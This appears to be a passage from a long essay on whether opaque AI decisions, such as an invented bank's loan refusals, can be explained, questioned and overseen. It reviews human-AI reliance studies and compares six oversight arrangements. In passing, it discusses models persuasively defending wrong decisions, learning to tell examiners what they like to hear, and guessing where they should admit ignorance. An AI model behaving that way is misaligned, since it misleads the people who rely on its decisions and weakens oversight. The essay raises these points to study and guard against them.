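Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that most test questions also highlight the morally important facts for the model, and rarely test whether it notices that it needs more information. In their own tests, models reasoned as well as people or better under favourable conditions, but had trouble picking out what mattered among irrelevant details. The loan applicant's file is more like the second case, because nothing in it flags the three missed payments as possibly excusable. A good decision-maker would have to think of asking why they were missed.

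### Answers taken from the calculation itself

Questioning would be more informative if the answers had to come from the calculation that produced the decision. In his doctoral thesis, *What do you base that conclusion on?*, Berman (2026) sets out to design a system that answers this way. He begins with a tool that the Swedish public employment service introduced in 2020 to help decide what support jobseekers should get. It uses a neural network to predict whether someone will find work within six months. Caseworkers see ten factors that influenced the prediction, such as the person's city and how long they have been unemployed, but not how each one affected it. One caseworker said it could be impossible to understand "what tilts the scale" when the answer was no.

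Berman studied how people explain their judgements to each other, including doctors discussing medical cases, and rewrote the conversations as if one speaker were an AI. He found that people often leave part of an argument unsaid. "You missed three payments" explains a refusal only if the listener fills in that missed payments raise the risk of default. His method extracts both the stated and unstated parts from a generalised linear model, a type of formula that includes logistic regression. He proved that listeners who fill in the unstated part will draw correct conclusions about the model. Orthopaedic surgeons who tried explanations from a spinal surgery decision tool found them informative and could interpret them correctly.

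The invented bank could use this method, because logistic regression reproduces its four estimates. The formula works with odds, the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. For someone with an ordinary income and a clean record, the odds are 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11. A low income multiplies them by 1.71 and missed payments by 1.98, which gives the applicant odds of about 0.38, or a 0.27 chance of default. The two factors interact if we add probabilities, but not if we multiply odds. The system could therefore truthfully tell her that missed payments roughly double anyone's odds of default, whatever their income.

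According to the University of Gothenburg's *How AI can become more transparent and reliable*, a language model can still interpret the applicant's questions and word the replies, as long as the content comes from the predictive model. This prevents the chatbot from inventing reasons, but the method doesn't cover deep networks, and Berman has yet to test the full dialogue system on users. The system's answers also explain a decision without justifying it. If the applicant asked whether payments she missed while in hospital should count against her, nothing in the formula would answer her question. Similarly, the old Digitalis Advisor could print its rule about calcium but not the reason for it.

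### What helps a bad decision survive questioning

A more persuasive model can defend its wrong decisions more convincingly, as well as its right ones. Henselmans and colleagues cite research in which leading models persuaded people better than well-prepared expert debaters did. *A moral Turing test* reports experiments in which people read justifications for choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time, and in especially difficult moral cases they favoured the machine's justifications. They were also less inclined to agree with a justification if they believed a machine had written it, whether or not one had. An examiner could therefore accept a defence too easily because it is persuasive, or distrust it unfairly because it seems to come from a machine.

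There is some evidence, though, that a false position can be harder to defend, at least when a model has been told to take a side it would otherwise reject. Henselmans and colleagues also describe studies in which two models debate a question with a known answer, and the one assigned the wrong side is less persuasive and tends to concede. The case of a lending model that has misread £3,100 as £310 is different, because refusal looks right given the facts it has.

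Training can make matters worse, because a model rewarded for doing well in an oral examination may learn to say what its examiner likes to hear. Libert and colleagues similarly warn that training on their own test's scores could make models follow rules rigidly instead of adjusting to the case, so for now they want people to use the test for checking models and not for rewarding them.

An examiner also relies on candidates to admit what they don't know, but a model may guess instead, and a marking scheme that penalises "perhaps" would favour models that guess. Suppose the applicant's lawyer asks three questions that the model can't answer, such as how often people who missed payments in hospital go on to default. If each reply is independent, a model that guesses 60% of the time will admit it doesn't know all three answers only about 6% of the time, compared with 86% for one that guesses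 5% of the time.

### The missing rate

The diagnostic test depends on two rates: how often questioning finds a flaw in the defence of a wrong decision, and how often it finds one in the defence of a right decision. In the invented example, these were 60% and 10%. The experiment by Henselmans and colleagues comes closest to measuring the second rate. Both options in their dilemmas were defensible, so if every verdict is treated as acceptable, the failure rates show how often an acceptable decision gets a flawed defence. On that assumption, the rate is about 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6, far lower for GPT-5.4 and far higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

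The first rate is unknown because none of the verdicts was known to be wrong. Without it, we can learn little from the 18.2% overall failure rate about how useful questioning is. Suppose a bank gets 900 of every 1,000 decisions right, and questioning finds flaws in the defences of 182. If those 182 include all 100 wrong decisions, every decision with a clean defence is right. But if the flaws are spread evenly, about 18 are in defences of wrong decisions and 164 in defences of right ones, and questioning gives the bank no reason to be more or less confident in any decision.

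*MoReBench* checked its marking scheme on answers that experts had written to be good, middling or poor, and the scores differed as they should. But a model that has made a mistake will usually write the best defence it can, not a deliberately poor one. To measure the missing rate, researchers would have to apply the four phases to decisions they know to be wrong.

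## Who should be able to defend the decision, and how can that be arranged?

In studies of people checking an AI's advice, researchers know which advice is wrong, so they can count how many errors the checker misses. The experiments on questioning could not measure this. If the bank put a loan officer between its model and the applicant, it would expect her to catch the model's mistakes and defend any refusal she signed. She would struggle to do either if she couldn't tell good advice from bad.

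### People who check an AI

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants first judged each review alone, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. For half, the words that had most influenced the AI were also highlighted using LIME. Those who saw only the verdict were right 55.5% of the time before the advice and 53.9% after it.

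The AI classifies 86% of such reviews correctly, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right only half the time. Participants would therefore have gained nothing by always following it, although Buijsman cites the study as a case of people ignoring a much more accurate adviser. The participants' problem was that they couldn't tell when the AI was right. The table shows how often they switched to the AI's answer after first giving the opposite one.

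| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 30% | 28% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 39% | 31% |

The highlighting seems to have made people more willing to accept correct advice, though the evidence is borderline. It did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice.

Schemmer and colleagues point out that a checker improves on the AI only if she corrects more of its mistakes than she adds by rejecting good advice. Suppose the bank's model is right about 900 of every thousand applications. An officer working alone would be right about 810, including 60 that the model gets wrong, but she would be wrong about 150 that the model gets right. If she reacted to disagreement as the participants without highlighting did, she would keep her correct answer in 43 of the 60 cases and her wrong answer in 106 of the 150. She and the model would then get 837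 right together, compared with 850 if she reacted as the participants with highlighted words did. Both totals are higher than hers alone but lower than the model's.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) list earlier studies in which explanations improved people's decisions. In almost all of them, the AI alone would have done better than people using its help. In one study, people recognised fake reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone recognised them 87% of the time.

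A more accurate system may also make its checkers less careful. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, judging them only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly divided the recruiters into four groups and told those with an AI roughly how accurate it was.

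| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | 20 seconds |
| 75% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| 85% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| 100% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the 85% system did worse than those with the 75% system because they paid less attention. The difference in time spent is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in correct decisions is only one percentage point and could easily be chance. The performance gap becomes borderline significant only on a score that also counts how confident recruiters were. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find this gap. He also notes that one group's description of its system mentioned "a few mistakes" and the other's mentioned "some mistakes".

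Collins thinks the employer should have removed the recruiters, because those given the 85% accurate system were only 74% accurate. Even recruiters whose system made no mistakes, and who knew it was almost always right, were only 85% accurate. Collins would have a good case if only accuracy mattered, but without the recruiters, nobody who had read the application could tell a rejected candidate what was wrong with it.

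Telling people how accurate a system is does not solve the problem. Buijsman describes a 2019 experiment in which people agreed with an AI 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and still 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Bansal and colleagues tested this with 1,626 people, who judged beer and book reviews and answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. People helped by the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve results significantly more than showing the AI's confidence. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

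*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that explanations have rarely taught people when to follow an AI, and that in many studies they made people worse at it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues suggest that this is because, in most experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. Someone who must read a whole passage to check the AI's answer to a comprehension question might as well answer it herself, or trust the AI without checking.

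They tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. In harder mazes, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers. People also accepted fewer when the explanation was easier to check and when a correct answer earned them more money.

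A suggested route through a maze is unusually easy to check, because anyone can follow it and see whether it hits a wall. Some parts of a loan decision are also easy to check. If the model's explanation gives the applicant's income as £310 a month, the officer can look at the payslip. But if it lists her missed payments as raising her estimate by 0.095, the officer would need a lot of data to find out whether they should have raised it by that much. The bank should therefore expect explanations to help officers catch wrong facts more than wrong weights.

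Language models' explanations are easier to read but not necessarily easier to check. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites research in which people believed long, plausible explanations without examining their accuracy or logic. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people responded correctly to advice more often when given explanations in ordinary language, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet they overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

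One experiment was more encouraging. According to Buijsman, Nicolas Spatola (2024) had people solve reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who got bare answers relied on it more, and kept doing so after it became less accurate. Explanations may therefore keep people alert even if they rarely expose a particular mistake.

People may do better to look at the evidence itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that people who used the AI's explanations in their decisions tended to say they relied on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to say they relied on the AI less. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrusted the AI may have been more inclined to read the evidence.

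### More trust and fewer appeals

People affected by a decision also respond to explanations. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, describes a study in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read about how the AI worked, another about how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

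Explanations raised participants' confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with one of how the AI worked, and to 4.33 with one of how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers found that explanations built trust mainly by making people feel the court respected them.

Being treated with respect matters, and a court that explains its decisions may spare people hopeless appeals. But the study gives no reason to think the rulings were right, since they were imaginary and participants couldn't check them. A general description of how an AI works reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of its recommendation did, though such a description does very little to show whether the AI was right in one person's case.

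If explanations discourage appeals equally whether a ruling is right or wrong, they leave more mistakes uncorrected. Suppose a court makes 100 wrong rulings, each against a different person, and an appeal always corrects the ruling. If 60% of those people appeal, 40 wrong rulings stand. If a reassuring explanation lowers that share to 45%, 55 stand. A useful explanation would make people with a weak case less likely to appeal and people with a strong case more likely to. To test for that, researchers would have to give people explanations of both sound and faulty rulings and compare how many of each they challenged.

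### Six arrangements

Adding an explanation and a human signature to each decision isn't enough, because people are poor at catching an AI's mistakes and are easily reassured. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed at least six other arrangements, some of which can be combined.

The House of Lords committee would allow a system that substantially affects people's lives only if it could fully explain its decisions. This would require developers to make the system explainable before anyone comes to harm, and it would give anyone who later has to check or defend a decision an explanation to work from. Its main weakness is that it would keep out useful systems. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) make a similar objection to Rudin's view that only readable models should make high-stakes decisions. They think engineers should weigh readability against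 performance, depending on who needs an explanation and when. For example, the driver of an automated car would probably have little use for an explanation during a journey, but an investigator would need one after a crash.

Supporters of proven reliability would let an institution use an opaque system if tests and regular audits showed that it worked. Their best argument is that patients want the right diagnosis above all, and a trial can measure how often they get it. Buijsman stresses that people come between the system and the final decision. A hospital should therefore test its doctors and the system together. He accepts that if an opaque system still produces better results, nobody can object to it based on results alone.

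A good record is much less useful to someone who thinks her own case is one of the mistakes. Buijsman adds that institutions improve by correcting mistakes, which is harder if nobody knows what caused them. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light. People could easily guess why, but the causes of a lending model's mistakes are unlikely to be as obvious.

As Buijsman describes it, a 2021 proposal by Michele Loi and his colleagues would have institutions publish a system's goal, how its designers turned that goal into something a computer can calculate, and how well the results meet it. Institutions would also report the system's biases and whether human oversight and appeals work. This covers much of what matters most about a system. If the software that selected patients for extra care had come with a public statement that it predicted spending, critics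 could have asked at once whether spending was a good measure of illness. But the loan applicant can't learn from published averages whether the bank reasoned correctly about her.

Buijsman proposes that a person should be able to defend the decision without mentioning the AI. Institutions would avoid systems that produce something close to the final decision, such as a risk score that a parole board can simply adopt. They could still use opaque AI for other parts of the work. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, he describes a system that suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish them. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from the test results, which she knows how to interpret. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI read each scan independently, and if either suspected cancer, the woman had further tests.

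This arrangement best avoids the problems found in the experiments on checking, because nobody has to decide whether to overrule a machine. But the person may decide less well than the AI would have, and she may be less independent than she seems. At the health insurer whose software pays the easy claims, employees examine the rest unaided, but they can work out that the software didn't approve those claims. A person can also give a good defence that has little to do with why she decided as she did, as the experiment with the switched photographs showed.

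In 2023, computer scientist Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI, in which a person suggests possible answers and the system gives evidence for and against each one without recommending any. He argues that people who receive a recommendation tend to accept or reject it instead of thinking the problem through. "Justifiable AI", by contrast, proposes generating an argument for an answer that a model has already chosen.

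Bansal and colleagues' pilot study lends Miller some support. People were less inclined to follow wrong advice when the study highlighted words that supported the opposite verdict as well as words that supported the AI's. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (Ferreira and Monteiro, 2021) describes a tool for chest X-rays that does part of what Miller proposes. A doctor can ask it about a condition she suspects, see where on the image it found something relevant, and compare the image with normal and abnormal examples. The doctors who tried it often also wanted information from outside the image, such as the patient's history or how common the disease is.

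Weighing evidence takes longer than reading a recommendation, and a busy doctor may not do it. The system can also influence the decision by leaving out evidence. A loan officer who sees three points for refusal and two against may not think to ask whether the applicant was in hospital if the system never mentions that he was.

McDermid and colleagues discuss a method from industries such as aviation, where developers often have to present an assurance case before a system goes into service. This is a documented argument that the system is safe enough to use, with evidence for each step. For the bank's model, it might include these claims:

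- The old loan records resemble the people who apply today.
- The incomes and missed payments on file are almost always correct.
- Among applicants with an estimate of 0.27, about 27% default, and this also holds for recent arrivals from abroad.
- Staff who review refusals find most of the errors that the bank has planted in test files.
- The bank has a good reason for its cut-off and for counting a low income against people.

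A regulator could challenge any of these claims and ask for the evidence. To support the fourth claim, the bank would have to measure whether its reviewers catch mistakes. The fifth needs a person, because McDermid and colleagues hold that technical methods can describe how a model works but can't supply the reasons that justify using it. The bank could also revise the argument as results came in. The main weakness is that the company seeking approval writes the argument. McDermid and colleagues also admit that engineers have no agreed best way to test systems that learn from data. Even a good argument for the system as a whole doesn't show whether the bank was wrong to refuse a particular applicant.

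### What each would permit

The table applies the six arrangements to three uses of an opaque network. The bank's network refuses loans automatically. A hospital's network reads scans for cancer and found more cancers than radiologists did in a trial. A parole board's network predicts which prisoners will reoffend.

| Arrangement | Loan refusal | Cancer diagnosis | Parole decision |
|---|---|---|---|
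| Full explanation before use | No opaque network. The bank could use a readable model. | No opaque network, even though it finds more cancers. | No opaque network. The board could use a few simple rules. |
| Proven reliability with audits | Automatic refusals, if the bank tests its estimates by lending to some people above the cut-off. | The network, if patients do better when doctors use it. | A risk score only for prisoners like those the board has released before, since it can't check the rest. |
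| Published goals and performance | Automatic refusals, if the bank publishes its goal, cut-off and error rates. | The network, with its results for different groups of patients. | A risk score, with its error rates and an account of how the board uses it. |
| A human who can defend the decision without citing the AI | Automatic approvals. An officer decides the other cases unaided. | An independent second reading that can lead to more tests. A doctor makes the diagnosis from those. | Help with finding records and choosing assessments, but no risk score. |
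| Evidence for and against | Evidence for an officer, who decides. | Evidence about each diagnosis the doctor is considering. | Evidence on both sides for the board, but no risk score. |
| Documented safety argument | Automatic refusals, if the regulator accepts the argument and the bank can correct mistakes. | The network, if the argument covers how doctors will use it. | A risk score, if the board can show that members recognise bad predictions, which the experiments make doubtful. |

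For the loan, Buijsman's arrangement combined with published error rates looks best. The bank would refuse someone only if the model didn't approve her and an officer then found a reason to turn her down, so it would probably refuse fewer people wrongly. It would also make more bad loans, because officers would accept some applicants who go on to default. The extra staff time is modest. If the bank receives 20,000 applications a year and the model doesn't approve 3,000 of them, officers who spend half an hour on each will need 1,500 hours, or about one full-time job. The applicant could tell an officer about her hospital stay and get an answer from someone with the power to lend to her.

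Cancer is the easiest of the three cases, because a biopsy can confirm or rule out a cancer that the network flags. The doctor can then defend the diagnosis from the biopsy without knowing how the network read the scan. If she and the network both wrongly clear a patient, there is no biopsy to reveal the mistake, so the hospital would still need a trial to show how often that happens. Some patients would miss an early diagnosis if a rule banned the network until it could fully explain its decisions, and the experiments give little reason to think that the explanation would help doctors catch its mistakes.

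Parole is harder, partly because no test can confirm that a prisoner would reoffend. The insurer's arrangement doesn't carry over either, because it depends on approvals that nobody needs to contest, and a prisoner's victims and neighbours may well contest his release. A tired board might also adopt a risk score without thinking, so it should probably do without one and use AI only to gather evidence for both sides. But human boards make mistakes too, and there would be more reason to trust them with the decision if they had to publish how many of the prisoners they release reoffend and how often two panels decide the same file differently.
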